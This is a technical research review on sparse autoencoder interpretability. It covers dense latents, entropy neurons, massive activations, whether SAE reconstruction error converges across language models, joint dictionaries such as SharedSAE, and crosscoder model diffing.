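Labels written from the snippets where a latent fires most strongly fail if the latent tracks something that isn't visible in them. For example, latent 15287, one of the alphabet latents, fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 next tokens it affects most start with R. Its function is clear, since it makes words starting with R more or less likely, but a labeller shown only the text where it fires could easily miss this.

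The entropy latents are harder to describe, because the tokens they promote don't help either. Most of these tokens are oddities that rarely appeared in training. Sun and colleagues found a description only by deleting the latent's direction and measuring the whole output distribution. For position latents, they had to compare the activation with distances in the text. Labels for context-binding latents were specific when written from a single text, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series", but vague when written from several, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

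A dense latent may have an ordinary label that becomes clear only when the latent is checked on other data. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searched for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in one language but are specific to that language. Such a latent's label is the language, but that label would be hard to find from text in that language alone. Density therefore depends on the mix of text used to measure it.

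So at least some dense latents have a clear function and are hard to describe because of the test, but this can't be assumed for the rest. Sun and colleagues could not interpret one pair of latents, which consistently reconstructs most of the highest-variance direction. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar latent in a different SAE design. It fires on 20% of tokens and also has no apparent token-level meaning.

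### Same function or same signal?

Sun and colleagues found opposite pairs of dense latents in two models, but they did not test whether a dense latent in GPT-2 and one in Gemma respond to the same signal. Most of the cross-model evidence comes from neurons and single entries of the activation vector.

Entropy regulation has the widest support. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that raises the entropy of the output and another that lowers it. Their output directions have a cosine of −0.886, much like a pair of dense latents. GPT-2 Small has an even clearer pair. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They fixed a neuron at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the normalisation factor free to respond and once with it held fixed. Holding the factor fixed made no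 significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but much of the effect of six entropy neurons depended on normalisation. These six neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions, and the unembedding nearly cancels what they write there.

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA 2, although the strength of the effects varied. This is good evidence that different models develop the same mechanism, but it does not show that the neurons fire on the same tokens. Even the six in GPT-2 Small behave differently from one another. In one experiment, they gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, and capped individual neurons' activations at their earlier average during the repeat. Capping one neuron lowered the entropy by up to 70%, while capping two others raised it slightly. If neurons in the same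 layer can share a mechanism but differ this much in their effect on the same text, a shared mechanism in two models is weak evidence that their signals match.

More recent work has not closed this gap. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) identified entropy neurons in several further models. Deleting these neurons had a larger effect than deleting random ones on whether the models relied on the prompt or on memorised facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models keep most of their entropy neurons after further training, such as the training that turns them into chatbots. But the further-trained model starts from the original's weights, so this shows that the neurons persist, not that separate models converge on them.

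The mechanism of entropy neurons also depends on the architecture. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, in which these neurons no longer work. Entropy neurons may therefore recur because most language models normalise their activations before the last step, rather than because the models learned the same thing from text.

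There is evidence that position signals themselves recur across models. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Some of the matched neurons depend only on a token's position in the text, and these carry nearly the same signal on the same text. The result resembles earlier findings in Meta's OPT models. GPT-2 and OPT both add a learned vector for each position to their input, which might explain the similarity. But Gemma 2 has no such vectors and still has latents for position in the text. There is no comparable evidence for the sentence and paragraph latents, which Sun and colleagues were apparently the first to describe.

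Gurnee and colleagues report that other dense neurons, which have very high firing rates and are mostly in the first quarter of the network, had little excess correlation with neurons in models trained from other seeds. This is evidence against a one-to-one match between neurons, but not against a shared subspace, which excess correlation can miss.

Correlation could completely miss a function that context-binding latents share across models. Suppose two models each use one line to separate the topics of a text, but assign topics to its two sides arbitrarily. On a text about a casino sale, "casino" might be positive in Model A and negative in Model B. The two signals might then correlate at 0.9 on half of all texts and −0.9 on the other half, so their overall correlation would be about zero. However, the evidence for context-binding latents so far comes only from Gemma 2 2B.

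### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations, the extreme entries described in the previous section, serve the same function across models but are implemented differently. They occur on only a few tokens, so they are not dense, but Sun and colleagues suggest some of the unexplained nullspace latents may track a related signal.

That signal is the attention sink. Attention lets each token gather information from itself and earlier tokens, with weights that must add up to 1. When nothing relevant is available, most of the weight goes to an uninformative token, usually the first. Gurnee and colleagues found that in a typical attention head in GPT-2 Medium, the output from the first token is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Attending to the first token therefore almost switches the head off. Massive activations usually occur at this same token.

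Massive activations follow a similar overall pattern in many models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which draws mainly on the Llama and Qwen families, describes them as limited to intermediate layers, a few entries and a few tokens. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. But how they arise may differ between models, since *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

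McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared models that differed only in their training seed. In three copies of Pythia-410M, the three largest entries at the sink were:

| Copy | Largest entries |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No entry appears twice, as expected if each run's top three were a random draw from the 1,024 entries. In the default copy, the top three had stopped changing by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and were the same on ten unrelated passages. Each run therefore seems to settle on an arbitrary set early in training and keep it.

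Coordinates can't be compared between models without a map, so different entry numbers alone don't show that the signals differ. The position of the sink token also varied between seeds, which is stronger evidence of a difference. If the sink is on the first token in one copy and on a later token in another, no rotation of the activation space will make the two signals match on the same text.

Massive activations, which are conspicuous but hard to label, may also recur across models more because developers use similar training recipes than because of what the models learn from text. McClendon and colleagues found that the overall size of activations keeps growing or not depending on weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. They also cite Park and others (2025), who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a different optimiser (the procedure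 that updates the weights) and did not get the usual outliers.

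## Does SAE reconstruction error converge across models?

SAE error behaves similarly in several language models, but no published study appears to have predicted one model's error from another model's activations or error. So nobody knows whether the error has the same content in different models. Some of the content is probably shared, because part of the error is ordinary features that the dictionary was too small to include.

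### Features the dictionary had no room for

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) identified such features by SAE stitching, which moves latents between SAEs of different sizes. Unlike model stitching, SAE stitching needs no trained map, because both SAEs belong to the same model.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a post by Bussmann and Leask on the same work, compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. A latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the smaller SAE's error when added individually. Of the other 879, 598 increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Adding all the novel latents cut the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%, about half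 of the gap between the two SAEs.

One novel latent in the larger SAE fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity with the novel latent is only 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. This part of the error is easy to describe once a dictionary has a latent for it.

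When Wang and colleagues doubled the size of their dictionaries, the average best match between Pythia and Mamba rose slightly. It should have fallen if the features that the smaller dictionaries missed were mostly specific to one model. The comparison is rough, because a larger dictionary also has more candidates for each match and splits old latents into finer ones. Still, the result gives no sign that the features a small dictionary misses are less universal than the ones it captures.

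The SAE, as well as the model, affects which features end up in the error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that small SAEs trained on points from a circle could slightly lower their loss by spreading more latents around it. An SAE that does this in a language model may have fewer latents left for rare features. The training text matters too. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained for one domain explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. Two models' errors could therefore differ just because their SAEs differ in size or training text.

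### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

In 2024, Gao and others at OpenAI measured how SAE error falls as dictionaries grow. The best fit was a power law plus a constant, which implies that some error would remain however large the SAE became. They speculated that activations contain denser structure, such as Gaussian noise, that a sparse dictionary can't capture. Under a power law with no constant, every doubling of the dictionary would cut the error by the same percentage. In the SAEs that Bussmann and Leask used, doubling the dictionary from 768 latents cut the squared error by 18%, but the last doubling, to 98,304, cut it by only 5%.

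Researchers have debated whether SAE error is unusually harmful. Gurnee reported in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024) that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, found that this gap disappeared with a more realistic baseline, in which the added error pointed along the difference between two real activations. This is probably because activations hardly vary along most random directions, so later layers have learned to make little use of them. SAE error seems to lie along directions that the model does use, which makes it more interesting to compare across models than random noise.

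### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues took up the question of what the remaining error is made of. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on text from the Pile, a large public dataset, and collected about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted two regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest:

size of the error: ‖e‖² ≈ a · x

error vector: e ≈ b x

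Here x is the activation, e is the SAE error, a is a vector and b is a square matrix. Engels and colleagues report that the regression for the error's size explained 70% to 95% of the variance, but less in the first and last few layers. The regression for the error vector explained 15% to 72%, with lower values for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents.

The invented SAE from the first section shows why a linear map can predict error. At "Tuesday", the activation was (3.1, 1.5, 1.2) and the error was (0.1, −0.1, 0.4). The error was largest in the third coordinate because no latent pointed along it. Suppose the SAE always misses a third of that coordinate. Then b can predict the missing amount from the activation, so the linear error is (0, 0, 0.4) and the nonlinear error is (0.1, −0.1, 0).

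Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but b does more than make up that difference. If it did nothing else, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the two.

They then measured the share of variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map accounts for:

nonlinear share = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + b x)

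where x̂ is the reconstruction. In the middle layers, this share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linear error. In other layers, the nonlinear share fell slightly. Larger SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a large SAE's.

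To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three ingredients:

error = absent features + dense content + introduced error

Absent features, such as "make sure", are ones the dictionary has not learned. Dense content is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of features. Introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes about the features it has learned. The distinction matters for convergence because absent features and dense content belong to the model, while introduced error might change if someone retrains the SAE.

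Engels and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations made from an SAE's reconstructions, so they knew every feature. Noise added to these activations appeared in their estimate of dense content, with a correlation of 0.98. Noise added to the reconstructions of these activations appeared mainly as nonlinear error, with a correlation of 0.90. They concluded that linear error probably consists mostly of absent features and dense content, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so the conclusion depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions.

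The researchers also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one Gemma 2 9B SAE's error, which were about equal in size. The new SAEs left about 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Labels for latents learned from the linear part were about 5 percentage points better at predicting when those latents fired than labels for latents learned from the nonlinear part. Both results fit the idea that linear error contains more unlearned features, but the differences are small and come from a single starting SAE. A sparse dictionary could still capture about 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error has some structure. It also hurts the model's predictions, which improved roughly in proportion to each part's size when the researchers put that part back into the model's activations.

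Another result from Engels and colleagues is harder to fit to the theory. They replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for a better combination of latents on each token. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. If nonlinear error came from an encoder that picks the wrong latents or values, a better encoder should have reduced it. Either the SAE's directions are slightly wrong, which no encoder can correct, or some nonlinear error comes from the model's own structure. We would expect the error to recur in other models only in the second case.

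### Similar behaviour, possibly different content

The results for Gemma and Llama are good evidence that SAE error behaves similarly in different models. But Engels and colleagues always predicted a model's error from that model's own activations. If Model A's error came mostly from features of computer code that its SAE hadn't learned, and Model B's mostly from unlearned features of history, each error could be predicted with an R² of 0.5 even though the two had nothing in common.

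Similar amounts of error are even weaker evidence of convergence. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in a trained Pythia-70m as in an untrained one. An untrained model has learned nothing, so similar amounts of error can come from the architecture, the input text and the SAE method. Repeating the regressions of Engels and colleagues on an untrained model would show whether a similar split into linear and nonlinear error can also come from these sources.

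The measured error also depends on which variance researchers count. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which massive activations dominate, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. Across the models they examined this way, the unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. SAEs for two models may therefore differ greatly in total variance explained but have similar error outside the dominant direction, or the reverse.

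There is also indirect evidence against convergence in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026). The paper trained SAEs on a variety of models, including image and text models, and found that latent values were usually more similar across models than the activations they came from. It models a representation as a sparse sum of shared attributes plus an estimation error that depends on the model and its training. If SAE error were mostly this estimation error, it would be largely specific to each model.

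The comparison doesn't isolate the SAE error, though. Turning activations into latent values also removes the overlap between feature directions, which could raise similarity even if the discarded error were shared. Estimation error should be larger for rare words, because the model has seen fewer examples of them. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree less on rare words. If the same holds for SAE error, that error should converge more on common tokens than on rare ones.

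### What happens when one model's SAE runs on another?

The closest published experiments move an SAE from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a pair of linear maps (each with a constant added) between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. One map carries activations down to the smaller model and the other carries them back up. To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, they mapped each activation down, ran the SAE and mapped the reconstruction up again. The shares of variance left unexplained were:

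| Model pair | SAE on the smaller model | Same SAE carried to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 42% |

It is tempting to conclude from the right-hand column that the larger models contain much that the smaller ones lack. But the carried SAE's error combines two things. Writing D for the map down and U for the map up, and leaving out constants, it is

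x_B − U(SAE_A(D x_B)) = (x_B − U D x_B) + U(D x_B − SAE_A(D x_B))

The first bracket is what the two maps lose, and the rest is the smaller model's SAE error mapped into the larger model's activation space. Some loss is unavoidable because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions. A test of convergence would have to compare U(D x_B − SAE_A(D x_B)) with the error of an SAE trained on the larger model, and neither term is that error. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines a score for how well one model's latent values reconstruct another's activations, but this score also doesn't measure whether the models' reconstruction errors agree.

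Chen and colleagues also compared the activations of individual latents, and their direct effect on the next token, before and after the transfer. Latents that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, some of the features missing from a larger model's SAE may not exist in the smaller model.

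Many researchers have also run a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned version of the same model. Kissane and others reported in 2024 that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. Like the persistence of entropy neurons through further training, this is weak evidence about convergence. If fine-tuning barely changes the activations, the same SAE must leave nearly the same error in both models.

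A failed transfer is no more informative. Fine-tuning may have moved the activations so far that the old SAE no longer fits them, even if an SAE trained on the new activations would leave out the same features as the old one. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a rotation alone fixed such a failure between separately trained copies of Pythia.

### What linear alignment would imply

A more promising argument relies on the linear error being a linear function of the activations. One model's activations can therefore predict another model's linear error, but only if they predict its activations extremely well.

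Let x_A and x_B be the two models' activations on the same token, with averages subtracted, and let M be the best linear map from A to B. Then

x_B = M x_A + r

where r is the part of B's activation that A can't linearly predict, and is uncorrelated with x_A. Model B's linear error is b x_B, so

b x_B = b M x_A + b r

Model A predicts b M x_A and misses b r. The share of the linear error that it predicts is

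R² = 1 − E‖b r‖² / E‖b x_B‖²

where E is the average over tokens. The matrix b is close to zero along directions that the SAE reconstructs well, and large along directions that it reconstructs badly. A's success along the well-reconstructed directions therefore counts for almost nothing here.

In a hypothetical example, B's activations vary along two directions, with variances of 90 and 10. Model A predicts 99% of the variance along the large direction and 20% along the small one, or 91% of the total. B's SAE misses 5% of each value along the large direction and 60% of each value along the small one, so the linear error has variances of 90 × 0.05² = 0.225 and 10 × 0.6² = 3.6. Model A fails to predict 1% of the first variance and 80% of the second, or 2.88 of the total 3.83. It therefore predicts 91% of the variance in B's activations but only 25% of the variance in B's linear error.

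One can still work out a guarantee. If b never lengthens a vector, which should be roughly true of an SAE that doesn't overshoot, then b r can't have more variance than r. Let u be the share of B's variance that A fails to predict, and v the share that belongs to B's linear error. Then

R² ≥ 1 − u/v

The SAEs that Chen and colleagues started from left 11% to 21% of their own model's variance unexplained. If about half of an error that size is linear, v is roughly 0.05 to 0.1. Even at v = 0.1, A would have to predict more than 90% of B's variance to guarantee a positive R² for the linear error, and 98% to guarantee an R² of 0.8.

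For some pairs, the unpredicted part r matters to the model. Chen and colleagues fed activations from Gemma 2 2B through their linear map into the later layers of Gemma 2 9B. The hybrid did worse than either model alone, with a prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the larger model and 2.52 for the smaller one. For GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, the hybrid's loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 Small's 3.07. These losses don't measure how much of r falls along directions that the SAE misses, so that would have to be measured directly.

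### A direct test

Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B would be a convenient pair to test because they share a tokenizer and have public SAEs. The test would run both models on the same text, then predict the larger model's SAE error from the smaller model. The training and test text should come from separate documents. Engels and colleagues split their tokens at random, so neighbouring tokens from one passage could be in both the training and test sets. That probably made little difference with so many tokens, but more flexible predictors could benefit more from this overlap.

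Linear and nonlinear error need separate scores, and a linear regression from A's activations would give a misleading score for the nonlinear part. Suppose A were an exact rotated copy of B. Then any linear function of A's activations would also be a linear function of B's. B's nonlinear error is by definition what remains after the best linear prediction from B's activations, so the regression would predict none of it and would score zero despite perfect convergence. The predictor therefore has to include A's own nonlinear error or use a nonlinear function of A's activations, such as a small neural network.

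A nonlinear predictor could also help with the linear error. A feature may have its own direction in model B but share dimensions with other features in model A. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case where two rare features share one dimension. A simple nonlinear decoder can recover both almost perfectly, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. So a low score from a linear map would not prove that A lacks the feature.

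The scores would mean little without comparisons:

| Predictor | For B's linear error | For B's nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A on the wrong passages | Chance level | Chance level |
| The token and its position | Agreement due to the text | Agreement due to the text |
| Model A's activations and SAE error | Result of interest | Result of interest |
| B's own activations and the error of a second SAE on B | 1 by definition | What survives a new SAE seed |

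The baseline for token identity would be the hardest to beat. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared activations from 38,000 prompts with activations for single tokens on their own. The two were very similar in all models and layers, and the prompt's last token was often nearly the closest match. Two models could therefore have similar errors on "Tuesday" in every context just because both SAEs reconstruct that word badly. Engels and colleagues found that token identity predicted the size of the error better than the activations did in the first few layers, but much worse in later layers. Since many tokens are too rare for a reliable average, one could run B on each token alone and use the SAE error as the baseline prediction.

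The SAE-seed comparison gives a practical ceiling for nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on the same model, but only by how large their errors were on each token, not by which way the errors pointed. Suppose the token baseline explains 5% of B's nonlinear error, Model A explains 15%, and a second SAE on B explains 25%. The raw 15% looks like a failure, but as a share of what was achievable beyond the baseline it is

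(0.15 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.5

But if the second SAE did no better than the baseline, the nonlinear error would be an artifact of SAE training. A low score for Model A would then not be evidence about whether the models converge.

It would also help to test whether the error is harder to predict than other parts of the activation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) removed the part of a language model's activations that fixed word vectors could predict and, as a control, removed random subspaces with the same amount of variance. A similar control here could measure how well Model A predicts random subspaces of Model B's activations that have as much variance as the error. If A predicts both equally well, the error converges about as much as the rest of the activation does.

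A few extreme tokens could distort all of these scores. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. These tokens had massive activations and were usually the first token of a passage, sometimes a digit or an early content word. An R² computed over all tokens would measure little except whether the other model has massive activations on the same tokens. The paper excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median, and a test of convergence could use the same rule to score those tokens separately.

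Neuroscientists already run a comparable analysis on brains. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) predicts people's brain responses to the same episodes, then splits the covariance between different people's responses into a part from the predictions and a part from the residuals, which are what the predictions missed. The residuals accounted for 32.5% of the covariance, and because this part was shared between people, it could not be just measurement noise. For language models, one would map model A's activations into model B's space, then calculate how much of the covariance between the two comes from their SAE errors. This would detect shared content even if much of each error were specific to its model.

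The test should start with retrained copies of one model, such as the Pythia seeds, before moving on to Gemma. If the linear error does not converge between copies with the same architecture and training data, differences in size or data can't explain why. If it converges between the copies but not between the two Gemma models, the most likely explanation is that the larger model has features that the smaller one lacks.

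## Does a dictionary shared by several models cover the unlabelled part?

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once, instead of training separate SAEs and then looking for matches. Each model gets its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one list of latents. Latent 500, for example, has one direction in Model A and another in Model B, so researchers can compare its values in the two models without a rotation or a matching procedure. This also avoids the mismatch from training each model's SAE separately, which was probably the largest source of disagreement between Pythia and Mamba. The results so far suggest that models share many latents that lack a clear label, but they don't show whether models also share what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

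### One dictionary for four language models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on four base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They took activations from a layer about 85% of the way through each model. The models split text differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another. They therefore cut the text into short stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models, and used each model's activation at the end of each stretch. About 93% of the stretches were a single token in every model.

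For each stretch, every model's encoder gives a value to every latent. The method scales the four sets of values to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Without the scaling, Gemma would dominate the choice because its activations are much larger. Each model then reconstructs its activation from these 128 latents, using its own values. Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is

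loss = average of E(m→m) + average of E(m→m′)

where E(m→m′) is the relative error when the decoder of model m′ works from the values of a different model m. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model picks the latents for all four, so that each model can later use the dictionary alone.

The joint dictionary explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs of the same size. When one model's values went through another model's decoder, it explained 75%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the latents were selected partly using the target model, and the target's activations set the overall scale. Ognev and colleagues also ran a stricter test on an earlier version, which used only the source model to select the latents and fixed the scale in advance. They inserted the result into the target model and scored its next-token predictions on a scale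 where 0 is the score with the layer replaced by its average activation and 1 is the score with the layer unchanged. The average was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the target's own values.

Individual jointly trained latents also agreed well between models. When latents were selected separately for each model, the median correlation between models for a latent's values was 0.785, and 86% of the latents measured were above 0.5. That median is close to the 0.77 for two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds, and well above the median of about 0.45 for best matches between separate SAEs on different models.

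### Shared latents without clear labels

The shared dictionary is hard to label despite this much agreement between models, which suggests that models share more than the features people can describe. Ognev and colleagues labelled a sample of 100 latents and tested each label in all four models. Only 10.6% of the latent-and-model pairs reached their threshold for clarity, which measures whether a description is specific and unambiguous. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%. The researchers also wrote a label for each latent from each model's own examples and kept the clearest one. With these labels, 30% of latents passed in the model the label came from.

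The activation correlations, by contrast, cover nearly the whole dictionary. If the sample is typical, at most 30% of latents have a clear label while 86% correlate above 0.5, so at least 56% are well shared but lack a clear label. This estimate is rough because only 20 of the 100 sampled latents fire on less than 0.1% of tokens, compared with more than half of the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues do not report correlations separately for latents with and without clear labels. Doing so would answer the question more directly and require no new training.

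Some of these latents may only lack a good enough label. In another test, the researchers chose 90 widely shared latents, most of them not tied to a single token, and labelled them from each model's examples without seeing the other models' labels. For 88 of the 90, all four labels named the same concept. But matching labels can still be uninformative. In the first sample, latents 2727 and 20781 both received the label "word-initial uppercase fragment" in at least three models. Because this label fits two different latents, it can't predict when either one fires.

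Label clarity correlated at about 0.9 between models, so a latent that is hard to describe in Qwen3 is usually hard to describe in Llama too. This is mostly because the latents fire similarly across models, and the same label tested on similar activations should get a similar score. Still, the correlation makes it unlikely that many of these latents follow a clear rule in one model and mix unrelated contexts in another.

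The models agreed less on what the latents do. Faithfulness scores, which measure whether changing a latent causes the behaviour its label describes, had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 between models. A bad label adds noise to these scores, so a test without labels is more useful here. For 280 latents, Ognev and colleagues added the latent's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because this measure counts translations as different tokens. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. But the researchers had picked most of these latents partly for how well they were shared, so the result may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

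### Does training create the agreement?

Ognev and colleagues concede that their training loss rewards models for agreeing on two of the three criteria for sharing, namely whether they choose the same latents and whether they give them similar values. In an earlier version, removing the cross-model term from the loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The training method had an even larger effect when the researchers trained two older kinds of joint dictionary on the same four models. The median correlation was zero when each model chose latents on its own. A low score from a joint dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the models lack common features.

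A high score is more informative, because training can't make an encoder find a signal that isn't in the activations. The correlations come from text the dictionary was not trained on, and each encoder is only a linear map followed by a cutoff. If a latent's values agree between Qwen3 and Llama on new text, both models must contain the signal in a form that a linear map can largely extract, although neither model might use it.

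Ognev and colleagues answer the objection mainly by testing the dictionary on models that had no part in shaping it. They trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and then fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. When the new model chose latents by itself, it reached on average 98% of the variance explained by its own separate SAE, and the median correlation with the original models was again 0.785. A newer Qwen model with a different attention mechanism in most of its layers did almost as well. So the latents are not just a compromise among the models used in training. However, the new encoder still learns to reconstruct from latents that the original models select, so this test also rewards agreement.

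*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. It maps the activations of four models into a common space and trains a single SAE there. The sets of 32 active latents had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6 between models, so about 24 of the 32 were the same. The similarity was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE.

Other controls bypass the joint selection. Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that only one model used and found 66 whose correlation with the other models was low or undefined. In the raw encoder outputs, which were not limited to the top 128, 41 of the 66 responded in other models on the same text, and only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model alone. The decoder directions agreed less clearly, with an SVCCA similarity of 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

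The text could still explain some of the agreement, since all the models were given the same passages. The median correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia, which was not in the dictionary's training data, and the researchers conclude that sharing is a property of the models. But the models were again all given the same text, so this test doesn't rule out the text as an explanation. A better argument for their conclusion is that few latents simply detect a token. For the median latent, the most common token accounts for only 12% of the 50 places where the latent fires most strongly. Repeating the experiment on models with random weights would show how much agreement the text can produce without any learning.

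### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Researchers have also used joint dictionaries to look for differences between models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, in which each latent has a single value for both models but a separate direction in each. The loss is

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

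where fᵢ is the value of latent i, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are its directions in the two models. If training shrinks dᵢᴮ almost to zero, the latent contributes only to Model A and counts as exclusive to it.

Latents exclusive to one model were unusually hard to describe when Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version of it in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were polysemantic. At face value, this supports the view that models differ mainly in the part that is hard to label.

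Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest instead that the crosscoder produces this pattern because it has too few latents. Suppose that representing a feature removes 3 units of error and adds 1 unit of penalty in each model that has it. A latent for a shared feature then lowers the training loss by 4 units, and a latent for an exclusive feature by only 2. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to cover more content to lower the loss as much as a shared one, for example by combining two features. In artificial data with 700 features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. The researchers then reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents in a real crosscoder for shared content and gave those latents a much lower penalty. Exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a clear meaning.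 The researchers describe all of these results as preliminary.

Their explanation does not extend to the poorly matched latents that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia, because shared features do not compete with features exclusive to one model when each model has a separate SAE. But it shows that a dictionary can make exclusive content look polysemantic even when the underlying features are not.

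Many exclusive latents are not exclusive at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified two ways in which the penalty misleads. The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in one model. If a feature has strength s in the base model and the latent's value is 1, the crosscoder chooses the length w of the base direction to minimise

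(s − w)² + λw

The best choice is w = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 in the chat model gets a direction of length 1.5, but the same feature at strength 0.4 in the base model gets a direction of length zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the feature becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which a single feature can appear as two latents, each exclusive to one model. A shared latent with a value of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the penalty. Two separate latents, one for each model, add the same amount and reconstruct the activations equally well when they fire on the same tokens, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent.

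Minder and colleagues measured how strongly each of 3,176 apparently chat-only latents was present in the base model's reconstruction and in its error. Most of the latents failed the test for being specific to the chat model, and those most affected by the two problems also had the worst labels. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch and has no penalty on size, so two latents for one feature take up two places instead of one, and nothing pushes weak directions to zero. Both problems largely disappeared, and so did the link with poor labels. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopts the same kind of selection for this reason.

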